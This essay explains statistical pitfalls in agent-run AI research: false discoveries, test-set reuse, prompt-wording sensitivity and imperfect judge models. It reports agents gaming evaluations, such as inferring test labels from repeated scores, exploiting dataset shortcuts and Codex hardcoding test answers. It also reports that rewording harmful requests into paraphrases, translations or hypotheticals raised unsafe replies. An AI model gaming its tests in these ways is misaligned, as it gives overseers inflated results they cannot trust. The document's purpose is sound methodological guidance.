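In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) used agents to look for patterns in a model's behaviour, such as dishes for which it writes longer recipes in French than in English. When the agents relied on their own judgement instead of a statistical test, 40% to 95% of their discoveries were false, depending on the method.

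The team then had the agents spend half their queries finding patterns and the other half testing them on fresh outputs. To choose which patterns to accept, the team used e-BH, a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values. With K hypotheses and a target of α, e-BH accepts the k largest e-values if the smallest of them is at least K/(kα). For ten hypotheses and a 10% target, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 100, while four discoveries need at least 25 each. Unlike the original procedure, e-BH works regardless of how the tests depend on one another, so it suits an agent that tests many overlapping ideas. It brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target, but the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries with the same number of queries.

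Part of the loss comes from having to fix K in advance. An agent that allows for 100 hypotheses but tests only 40 faces a threshold two and a half times as high as necessary. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. To keep this valid, DISCO restricts what the agent can see of earlier results when choosing the next hypothesis. It made more true discoveries than comparable methods with the same 10% target.

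Madras and colleagues had no answer key, so they judged each discovery by trying to replicate it with 100 new queries. They note that a pattern may not hold beyond the particular way an agent generates its prompts. A pattern that the prompts themselves create would still replicate, so it would count as true.

### Which runs to log

All of these corrections depend on the number of tests. Suppose the ten p-values in the Benjamini-Hochberg example came from an agent that had tested 100 hypotheses and left out 90 with p-values above 0.05. Each limit would then be a tenth as large, so the smallest p-value, 0.001, would have to be below 0.0005. None of the four discoveries would survive, but a reader who saw only the ten p-values could not know this.

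The log therefore has to include every run, reported or not. For each, it should record the hypothesis, the code version, the seed, the test items and the score. Resubmissions of an unchanged model count as runs, and so do the attempts of other agents that share a leaderboard. Abandoned runs matter most, because agents often abandon a run on account of its results. Stopping a run after a disappointing interim score adds selection bias, while a crash before any score does not, and only a complete record can distinguish the two. The evaluation program should keep this record automatically, so that it doesn't depend on what the agent chooses to log.

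Even a carefully documented study can leave it unclear how many methods were tried. In one of Chen and colleagues' side experiments, the agents proposed 1,188 methods but trained and scored only 453. In the main study, the analysis of write-ups covers 1,601 methods, while the charts of the ten searches show 1,660 in total. For power seeking, the two counts are 125 and 162. Using 162 instead of 125 would hardly change how much luck is expected to raise the best score, but it would make a Benjamini-Hochberg limit about 30% stricter.

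## Scoring many ideas against the same test set

A held-out test set is data used only to score a method after it has been developed. The score is a fair estimate because the method cannot have adapted to the test items. If an agent uses that score to choose its next experiment, the next method depends partly on the test items, even if the agent never sees them, and its score is no longer a fair estimate.

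In the earlier example of 150 equally good methods, no method depended on another's score, and luck added about 9 points to the best of them. Adaptive reuse, where later methods depend on earlier scores, can add far more. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions and an agent scores many models that all guess at random. It discards every model that scores below 50% and lets the rest vote on each answer. Both steps are standard practice, so they would look sensible in a report. But the remaining models did well only because their guesses matched the answer key slightly more often than not, and voting combines these small advantages into a larger one.

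| Random models scored | Best single score | Score of the vote | Accuracy of either on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 96% | 50% |

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses this procedure to attack a competition leaderboard. An honest analyst can run into the same problem. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates such an analyst with 10,000 training items, 10,000 held-out items and 10,000 variables, all of them random noise. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, a check that seems like good practice, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data, although its true accuracy was 50%.

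### How fast the error can grow

Suppose an agent fixes k methods in advance and scores each on n items. For any one method, the chance that the score misses the true value by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k scores misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

If 100 methods are scored on the same 1,000 test items, then with 95% confidence every score is within 6.4 points of its true value. With 10,000 methods, the margin is 8.0 points. For k methods and n test items, the error grows roughly as √((log k)/n), so it increases very slowly as methods are added.

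If each method can depend on earlier scores, the error in the scores can grow like √(k/n), where k is the number of methods scored and n is the number of test items, until it reaches its maximum. An agent that runs ten times as many experiments may then need ten times as many test items to keep the scores as accurate.

The difference comes from the number of methods the agent might score. On a 1,000-item test, a score can take 1,001 values, and each value could lead the agent to try a different method next. After ten scores there are up to about 10³⁰ possible eleventh experiments, and a guarantee has to cover all of them. If the agent learned only "better" or "not better" each time, there would be at most 1,024 possible eleventh experiments. False discovery controls for streams of tests do not solve this problem, because they need valid p-values, which a reused test set may not provide.

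### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a program, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst consult the same held-out set many times. The analyst can use the training set freely but access the held-out set only through the program.

1. The analyst submits a function that gives each data item a value between 0 and 1, such as whether a model classifies the item correctly.
2. The program averages the function over the training set and over the held-out set. It checks whether the two averages differ by more than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, with some random noise added.
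3. If they don't, the program returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two averages roughly agree.
4. If they do, the program returns the held-out average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single data item can influence an answer. If no answer depends much on any one item, the analyst cannot fit a method to the quirks of those items. With high probability, every answer is within a chosen margin of the true value until the budget runs out, however the analyst chooses the questions. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set if the training and held-out averages disagree on relatively few of them.

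The published theorem's guarantee requires nearly 70 million held-out items to answer 1,000 questions to within 5 points, with a budget of ten disagreements and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues did not intend anyone to use the theorem's settings directly. With looser settings, 10,000 held-out items were enough to prevent the false 63% in their simulation. When they added 20 variables with a weak but real connection to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

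Fine-tuned language models can memorize their training examples, so the training average would often be far too high and the budget would soon run out. The theorem allows the first estimate to come from any other source, so an agent could use its own separate validation set instead.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm is simpler because it tracks only the best result so far. A competitor submits predictions for the test items, and the algorithm compares their error rate with the current record. If the new error rate is lower by more than a fixed step, the algorithm publishes it as the new record, rounded to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise it shows the old record.

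Suppose the record in the deception experiment is a lie rate of 26% and the step is 2 points. An agent sees 26% whether its method has a lie rate of 25% or 40%. A method with a lie rate of 21.7% changes the display to 22%. The agent therefore can't accumulate small lucky gains, but it also can't see small real ones, or tell a method that just missed the required improvement from one that did much worse.

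The Ladder guarantees that the displayed record stays close to the true performance of the best submission so far, with error growing at most like (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This is much smaller than √(k/n) when there are many submissions, but the guarantee can still be weak. Ignoring constants, the bound is 24 points for 1,000 submissions on 1,000 items, and about 6 points if the test set has 100,000 items.

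The algorithm did much better than this bound in tests. Blum and Hardt ran the voting attack against 4,000 test labels, using a version of the Ladder that sets its step automatically to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the record. The attack inflated the score no more than chance would inflate the best of many random submissions. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, the Ladder gave nearly the same ranking as the organizers' own scoring, and the few swaps among the top ten were not statistically significant.

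The guarantee weakens if one competitor controls several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Nine agents that share their findings should therefore share one record. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports another weakness, which causes severe overfitting when the test set is small.

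Hiding exact scores from a research agent may barely hurt its results. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models for eight machine learning tasks and told them only whether each new model beat the record. On all eight tasks, their models did at least as well on unseen data as those from agents that saw full scores.

Restricting feedback this much also gives a more useful guarantee. With at most 50 submissions, seven improvements and 5,000 validation items, the basic formula guarantees that the true accuracy is within 2.4 points of the score for the first model and within 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. With the 400 items of the deception experiment, these margins grow to 8 and 17 points. The reported drop in lying was 17 points, so a test that small could not guarantee much even with one-bit feedback.

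### Nine agents with unlimited scoring

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, shows what agents do when they can use a test set without such limits. The agents worked on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

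The study measures success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher)

"Student" is the accuracy of the strong model after training on the weak teacher's labels, and the fully supervised student is the same model trained on correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time, the fully supervised student 80% and the student trained on the teacher's labels 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. Each point of student accuracy here adds 0.05 to the PGR, so a few points gained by luck would noticeably change the result.

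The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about 4 billion. Each training run took less than two hours. The team built three tasks with two possible answers per item.

| Task | Training data and ordinary test | Test on different data |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two chat replies | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
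| Judge whether a maths answer is correct | Questions from DAPO-Math-17K | Questions from the AIME 2024 and 2025 competitions |
| Judge whether code is correct | Easy to medium questions from TACO | Harder questions from TACO |

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent started with a different, loosely worded research direction, and all nine shared findings and code. In a comparison run without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human result.

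The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 is very large, but the comparison is uneven. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had 800 hours to do it.

The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a remote server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set "essentially" a validation set, meaning data used to choose among methods during development. The 0.97 is therefore the best score from a search that used the test set throughout.

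### What the agents learned from the scores and the data

Some agents went beyond ordinary tuning. They trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation, so luck in one round carried over to the next. Some also compared the scores of slightly different submissions to infer the correct labels of individual test items.

In another exploit, an agent on the maths task noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so the student could do well without learning anything from its teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers had not predicted these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used exploits, but this does not remove the milder bias that comes from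 using earlier scores to choose each legitimate experiment.

Limiting the number of submissions suppressed the exploits only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same exploits. This is consistent with the theory, in which the danger depends on both the number of answers and how much each one reveals. A server that replied only "better" or "not better" would make it harder to infer labels, though a cleverly chosen submission could still extract some information.

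Neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder can detect a shortcut in the data, because the shortcut also works on fresh items from the same source. The tests on different data in this study were not enough either, because high-scoring ideas that exploited patterns in the maths and coding tasks also did well on the harder questions. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

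### Transfer to other tasks and a larger model

The team applied two methods that the agents had discovered on the chat task to the maths and coding tasks. They could adjust numerical settings but not add or remove parts of a method. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much less accurate on code.

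The PGR of 0.94 on maths is the best evidence that the agents found a method that works. Luck with the chat test items could not have raised the score on maths problems. If the researchers tuned the settings using the same maths scores, the figure is slightly too high, but tuning could hardly account for a PGR so far above the baselines, most of which were around 0.2. The code results show that a method can work on one task and still depend on conditions that another task doesn't meet.

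The last test used Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpful replies. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the idea tested as the agents' most effective method, but the full study identifies it as one that scored 0.78 on the chat task. The method that reached 0.97 was apparently not tested at this scale.

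The idea was to estimate which of the weak teacher's labels were likely wrong and correct them using the strong model's own preferences. Wen and colleagues think the trial failed because those preferences were too weak on the production data. They suspect they elicited the preferences badly, since they only asked the model to answer "A" or "B" and never let it reason first. This is plausible but untested. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and datasets on which the agents found them. One failed trial of one idea is little evidence against the others, but it shows that a high PGR on small models cannot replace a test on the model the idea is meant for.

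### Why people overfit less than theory allows

Machine learning researchers have reused public test sets for years, and the resulting overfitting seems much smaller than √(k/n) would allow. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

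The rest of the results count against overfitting to the old test sets as the explanation. The models stayed in almost the same order, and each extra point on the old test came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, later gains should have shrunk on new ones. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. Changing how they selected correctly labelled ImageNet images moved average accuracy by about 14 points. They could not rule out that reusing the old test sets had inflated all the models' scores by a similar amount.

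Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues avoided the problem of harder images in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by studying 120 Kaggle competitions. Competitors see their scores on a public part of the test set, while their scores on a private part decide the winner. One speech-recognition competition had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test items, so √(k/n) is about 2.8 and the theory doesn't rule out any amount of overfitting. Yet public and private accuracy among the top submissions differed by only about one point. Most competitions showed little or no overfitting, and the clearest exceptions had very small test sets or had not split their data at random.

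One reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect following the Ladder, so they ignore most of the information that could mislead them. Recht and colleagues add that researchers try a fairly narrow range of models, which tend to make the same mistakes. Bertran, Roth and Wu argue that successful methods can usually be described in a few words, which leaves little room for details of the test set.

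They tested this by giving a fresh agent a description of at most 32 tokens, along with the training data. At 38 of 41 points in the searches, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it. Even with full scores and up to several hundred iterations, the original agents showed no overfitting. This is good evidence that research agents do not inevitably overfit.

### Why agents may overfit more

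Those agents had at least 5,000 validation items per task, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test items. Alignment tests are often much smaller. For example, the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used averaged about 200 items each.

Agents can also follow a score more mechanically than most people do. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition to detect Higgs bosons in which one human team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, then fell from first place to eighth on the private data. A research agent can make such adjustments continuously. A team of agents with a shared forum can also pool what it learns from every score, whereas the thousands of submissions to a Kaggle competition come mostly from rivals.

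Incentives also affect overfitting. Kaggle competitors have a reason to avoid it because they know that the private test will decide the winner, but agents that know only about the visible score have no such reason. When Bertran, Roth and Wu gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs, the agents overfitted by more than 10% at 38 of 102 points. A fresh agent given a short description of the method failed to reproduce any of these 38 results. It also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64, so this check caught all the overfitting with few false alarms.

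In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) saw overfitting without any such instruction. They asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write a program that identifies Quran verses in imperfect speech transcripts, and scored it on data the agents could see. Codex wrote 19 to 41 verse identifiers directly into the program in each of its three runs, largely to memorize the answers to individual test items, while Claude Code never wrote any in.

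The team then held out 107 of the 258 recordings, told the agents about this, removed the correct answers from the error reports and isolated the runs from one another. The memorization stopped, but because the team made all four changes at once, it isn't clear which mattered most. Codex still wasted effort tuning its programs heavily to the visible data. This didn't make the underlying method worse, and on the held-out recordings its programs were better than Claude's at identifying and separating verses.

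Overfitting can also lead an agent to submit the wrong result. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on machine learning competitions in which agents would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had chosen their final submissions by test score instead of validation score. Part of that difference is luck, because choosing by test score also favours submissions that happened to suit the test.

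A safer arrangement for the deception experiment would use two sets of test items. The agent could score its ideas on the first set any number of times, learning only whether each idea beat the record. Someone else would write the second set from different sources and keep it sealed until the agent had committed to one method. If the agent saw its score on the sealed set and then tried to improve the method, the team would need to write a new sealed set.

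## Prompt wording and format

Test items may all be worded in the same way, even when they are new and come from new sources. Suppose the agent in the deception experiment wrote all 400 pressuring texts from one template, an email from an anxious manager. The 25% lie rate would then measure only how often the fine-tuned model lies in response to anxious managers. A sealed test set built on the same template would probably give a similar figure, even if other kinds of pressure made the model lie far more often.

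### How wording becomes a confound

Wording can also create a difference between two conditions. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a threat of being shut down makes a model lie more. The model reads a formal 200-word memo with headings and bullet points in the threat condition, and one friendly sentence in the control condition. It lies in 40% of its replies to the memo and 20% of its replies to the sentence. The agent reports that threats double the rate of lying, but the prompts also differ in length, tone and layout, any of which could explain the gap. Rerunning the experiment with the same two prompts reproduces the gap without showing which difference caused it.

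A better control would be a memo of the same length, tone and layout that announces something harmless, such as new office hours. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a control of this kind in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, which studied models that must choose between attending to a person or animal in little danger and saving an object from damage. In one experiment they kept the first part of a model's reasoning, inserted one sentence and let the model continue. The sentence either gave living beings priority over property, restated the physical risks, or was neutral. Compared with the neutral sentence, the priority sentence made four models choose the person or animal 19 to 38 percentage points more often, while restating the risks shifted choices towards the object by 0.7 to 5.2 points. Because all three sentences had the same number of tokens, the length of the added text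 can't explain the difference.

Matched texts still differ in wording, so an agent should also write several versions of each condition. The number it needs depends on how much models' responses change with wording that shouldn't matter.

### Formatting and crude scoring

The best-known early evidence comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which tested models on classification and multiple-choice tasks in formats that differed only in details such as capitalization, spacing, punctuation and the numbering of options. Accuracy differed between the best and worst formats by about 10 percentage points on average, and by 76 in the most extreme case, with LLaMA-2-13B. The effect persisted in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and when the prompt included more worked examples.

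Format could also change which model looked better. When one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least 2 points in one format, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least 2 points in another format. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 test items. In those cases, a researcher could have published significant evidence for either model by picking a format.

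These models are now old, and part of the spread may have come from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven newer models with 12 prompt templates. The conventional scoring program for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options and ignores what the model would write. Under this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

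Mathematics answers did not need a judge, because a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave about equally stable results. Sclar and colleagues scored answers by option probabilities or by matching the first words of the output, the kinds of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticize. The 76-point difference that Sclar and colleagues found is therefore poor evidence about how much a current model's answers depend on formatting.

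However, individual answers can change even when the average is stable. Human raters checked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates, and for 73% of the questions the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. These changes must have largely cancelled out in the averages.

### Harmful requests in five forms

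In safety testing, a single changed answer can matter because one harmful reply may be enough to cause damage. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 370 harmful requests from standard benchmarks. Each request was sent in its standard wording and in four other forms: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe reply in their standard wording but an unsafe one in at least one other form.

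| Model | Unsafe in the standard wording | Unsafe in at least one of five forms | Harmless requests refused only after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 18% |

Five attempts give a model more chances to fail than one, so Zhou and colleagues had to rule out random variation. They set the temperature to zero and sent the standard wording five times to two of the models. The replies often changed, with 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differing in wording, but none of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe with either model. Random variation in the replies is therefore very unlikely to explain the 6% and 9% of requests that became unsafe after rewording with those two models. The team did not run this check on the other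 three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest change.

The team also had a person label 185 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the labels closely matched the judge's in both Chinese and English. Some rewordings might have changed a request's meaning, so the team repeated the analysis using only those that the judge rated as faithful. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requests with at least one unsafe reply fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%. The same judge assessed both meaning and safety, so this check is not fully independent.

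No single form was the most dangerous for every model. Of 20 comparisons between a reworded form and the standard one, six showed a statistically significant difference, and in five of these the rewording made the model safer. Rewording also led models to refuse harmless requests they had previously answered. Testing with the standard wording was therefore a poor guide to how a model would handle a particular request and missed many of the worst cases, but it did not consistently make models look safer on average.

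Li and colleagues tested whether rewording prompts changed models' average behavior and found no reliable change. A language model rewrote each of their 285 prompts with instructions to keep every fact and option, and two other models screened the results, leaving 262. Four models answered each rewrite four times. For each model, the team measured how often it chose the person or animal and the share of prompts on which it did so at least once. All eight 95% confidence intervals for the change in these measures included zero.

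Some of these intervals are wide. For one model, the rate of choosing the person or animal fell by 6 points, with an interval from a fall of 22 to a rise of 10, so a large effect remains possible. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the interval ran from a fall of 6.3 points to a rise of 0.3, which rules out a large change. Li and colleagues say that the result does not show that arbitrary rewording has no effect. Their averages could also stay the same if rewording changed many individual choices in opposite directions, as it apparently did in the other two studies.

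### Treating prompts as a sample

An agent that reports a lie rate usually wants it to hold for prompts it did not write. The prompts in the experiment are then a sample of the possible wordings, just as the test items are a sample of the possible questions. With p prompts and n items, the variance of the mean score is approximately

variance of the mean ≈ (prompt variance)/p + (item variance)/n

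Prompt variance is how much the average score differs from one wording to another, and item variance is how much results differ from one item to another. Adding items reduces only the uncertainty that comes from item variance.

Results for Gemini 2.5 Pro give a rough idea of how much the outcome varies between wordings and between requests. Its rate of unsafe replies was 14.9% in the standard wording and 14.3%, 7.8%, 6.5% and 7.3% in the other forms, a standard deviation of about 4 points. For a yes/no result with a rate around 10%, the standard deviation between requests is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 30 points. With one wording and 370 requests, the standard error of the mean is √(4²/1 + 30²/370), or 4.3 points.

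| Wordings | Requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370 | 4.3 points |
| 1 | 3,700 | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 370 | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 370 | 1.8 points |

Adding four wordings cuts the error almost in half, while using ten times as many requests barely reduces it. The extra wordings don't have to require more model calls, because the agent can use each wording for a different fifth of the requests. The formula leaves out a term for wording effects that differ between requests. This term is usually small over hundreds of requests, so averages can stay fairly steady even when many individual answers change.

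The ratio of prompt variance to item variance differs between models. In Liu and Chu's *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), the template typically had more influence than the question on the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, though a change in these scores doesn't always change the answer. The 11 models tested were small, with at most about 4 billion parameters, so the finding is more relevant to alignment experiments on small open models than to those on the strongest systems.

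When an experiment compares two models, the relevant prompt variance is the variance in the difference between them. A wording that raises both models' lie rates by 5 points leaves the drop unchanged. But suppose five templates in the deception experiment give drops of 17, 12, 9, 4 and −2 points. The mean drop is 8 points, with a standard deviation of 7.3 between templates and a standard error of 7.3/√5, or 3.3. With so few templates, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 17 points. An agent that used only the first template would have reported a drop of 17 points, more than five standard errors from zero.

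The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973 and called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Language researchers would test many people on the same short list of words, then treat the people as a sample but the words as the whole language. A difference between nouns and verbs might have come from the particular nouns on the list. Testing more people would make the researchers surer about those words but not about others.

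Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis*, extends the argument to tasks and research sites. Few psychologists treat their tasks, sites or stimuli as samples, even though they clearly intend their conclusions to apply to other ones. According to the paper, ignoring this can "dramatically inflate false-positive rates" and lead to sweeping claims that the statistics don't support. "This method makes the model less deceptive" is such a claim if it rests on one template. Li and colleagues avoided part of the problem by treating their 34 physical scenes as the independent units, rather than the 285 prompts built from them. This helps explain why their intervals are so wide.

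It's hard to say what population a set of prompts represents. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their five forms are not a sample from any defined population, and three of the four rewordings relied on the same translation software. An agent that asks one model for 20 paraphrases may get 20 similar texts, which would make the effective number of prompts well below 20. Prompts written by different people in different genres, such as emails, chat messages and tool outputs, would support a broader claim.

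The mean may also be the wrong measure. Judging whether a determined user can get a harmful answer requires knowing how many requests fail under at least one wording. In the safety study, testing one form revealed on average 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five forms, and testing three revealed 85%. A sixth form would probably have revealed more failing requests.

### Choosing the prompt after seeing the results

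Agents often revise a prompt after seeing results, although the discussion so far has assumed that they choose the wording without knowing the outcome. They revise until the model "understands the task", and they may take the expected result as the sign that it does. In that case, they have selected the final prompt because it produced the expected result.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such a search can change a result in social science, where researchers use language models to label texts and then run statistical tests on the labels. They repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. Human labels served as the reference. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels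 showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68.3% of the hypotheses where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination reversed its direction.

Part of this comes from the number of combinations, since 18 models and five prompts already give 90 chances of a false positive. But researchers who weren't searching for a result would often have been wrong too. With a randomly chosen prompt, even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, averaging the error rate when an effect exists with the rate when it doesn't. The risk was highest for results close to the significance threshold, where small labelling errors can change whether a result is significant.

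Careful prompt design gave little protection. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, while the nature of the task accounted for 21%. Results are still easy to manufacture, because a prompt that gives a false positive on one hypothesis may give the right answer on the next, and someone who can see the results can pick whichever prompt gives the result they want for each hypothesis.

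### Registering a study for the next model

Preregistering a prompt does little to prevent p-hacking if the agent can already try it on the model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes preregistering the study for a model that hasn't been released yet. The researcher settles the prompts and settings on current models, then registers them along with the analysis and a rule for which future models qualify. The confirmatory study runs on the first qualifying model released after registration. In the paper's data, the median wait for a new model was about ten days.

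They tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and the right answer was presumably none. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days, where the second day was lower in calories about half the time. The team tested 20 models from four companies under 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, the sampling settings and the number of items per prompt. A configuration counted as manufacturing an effect if it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-generated, or at least 53% of second days as lower in calories.

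On the next model, 17 of 23 manufactured effects disappeared for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%). The team also preregistered its own test in March 2026. Seven configurations had manufactured an effect on the last model before registration, and six of them no longer did so on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards. In simulations with a real effect added to the diary data, the next model detected it about as often as a second test on the same model did.

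The 73% for the diaries is less impressive given the base rate, since 140 of the 184 usable results for that task across all the models (76%) fell below the 53% bar. A configuration that had worked on one model was therefore hardly more likely than any other to work on the next. The bar was also low, since random guessing on 100 pairs would reach it 31% of the time. Most of the manufactured effects were probably luck, and the new model gave the researcher a fresh draw, which is still valuable because the protocol allows only one. Thomas and colleagues note that merely waiting for a newer model would not help, since four of the six models released after their registration still had at least one configuration that manufactured an effect.

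The protocol fits studies that use a model as a measuring instrument, because whether a review is AI-generated does not depend on which model reads it. In alignment research, the model is often the subject of the study. If a training method reduces lying in one model but not in its successor, the first result may have been luck, or the two models may differ. To distinguish between these explanations, the agent would also need to test new prompts on the original model.

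For the peer reviews, 26% of the manufactured effects survived on the next model, compared with a base rate of 12%, so luck does not explain all the results. Four of the six surviving effects involved prompts that contained ten reviews each. With the basic ten-review prompt, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in that order, mislabelled 3%, 3% and 13% of human reviews. A researcher who registered that prompt after the first model would have "confirmed" a false finding on the second, and could have done so again on the third with a larger effect.

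Repeating an experiment on a new model does not protect against a bias that both models share, or against a confound in the prompts, such as threats that are always longer than their controls. If the prompts are registered, the next model is guaranteed to be tested with the same confound.

Changing the format would have exposed the error in the peer-review task immediately. When the same three models received one review at a time, they labelled at most 1% of the reviews as AI-generated. An agent could therefore register a set of formats instead of a single prompt and have someone else write the final wording after the new model comes out.

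## Language models as judges of the outcome

The judge, like the model under test, follows a prompt. The lie rates of 42% and 25% in the deception experiment depend on how accurately the judge classifies the replies, and its classifications can change with the wording of its prompt and the style of the replies.

### Two error rates

A judge can go wrong in two ways, like a medical test. Suppose it looks for harmful replies. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it lets through. The rate it reports is

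measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term counts harmful replies the judge caught, and the second counts false alarms.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show the balance between the two. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave a set of language models the same 1,400 or so items from seven safety benchmarks, about half of them harmful, and asked the models whether to flag each one. The last two columns below give the formula's results for the error rates Hu measured.

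| Judge | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | Measured rate if 20% are harmful | Measured rate if 40% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 85% | 86% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54% | 10% | 17% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25% | 6% | 20% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19% | 10% | 24% | 38% |

OLMo's measured rate is close to the true rate of 20% only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel. When the true rate doubles, the measured rate rises by just 7 points. Stronger judges should do better than these small models, but the pattern is general: if a judge has the same error rates in both arms of an experiment, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) points out that equal accuracy in both arms only rescales an effect. A judge that does better than chance will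 then understate the effect, but won't create or reverse one.

### How style can create an effect

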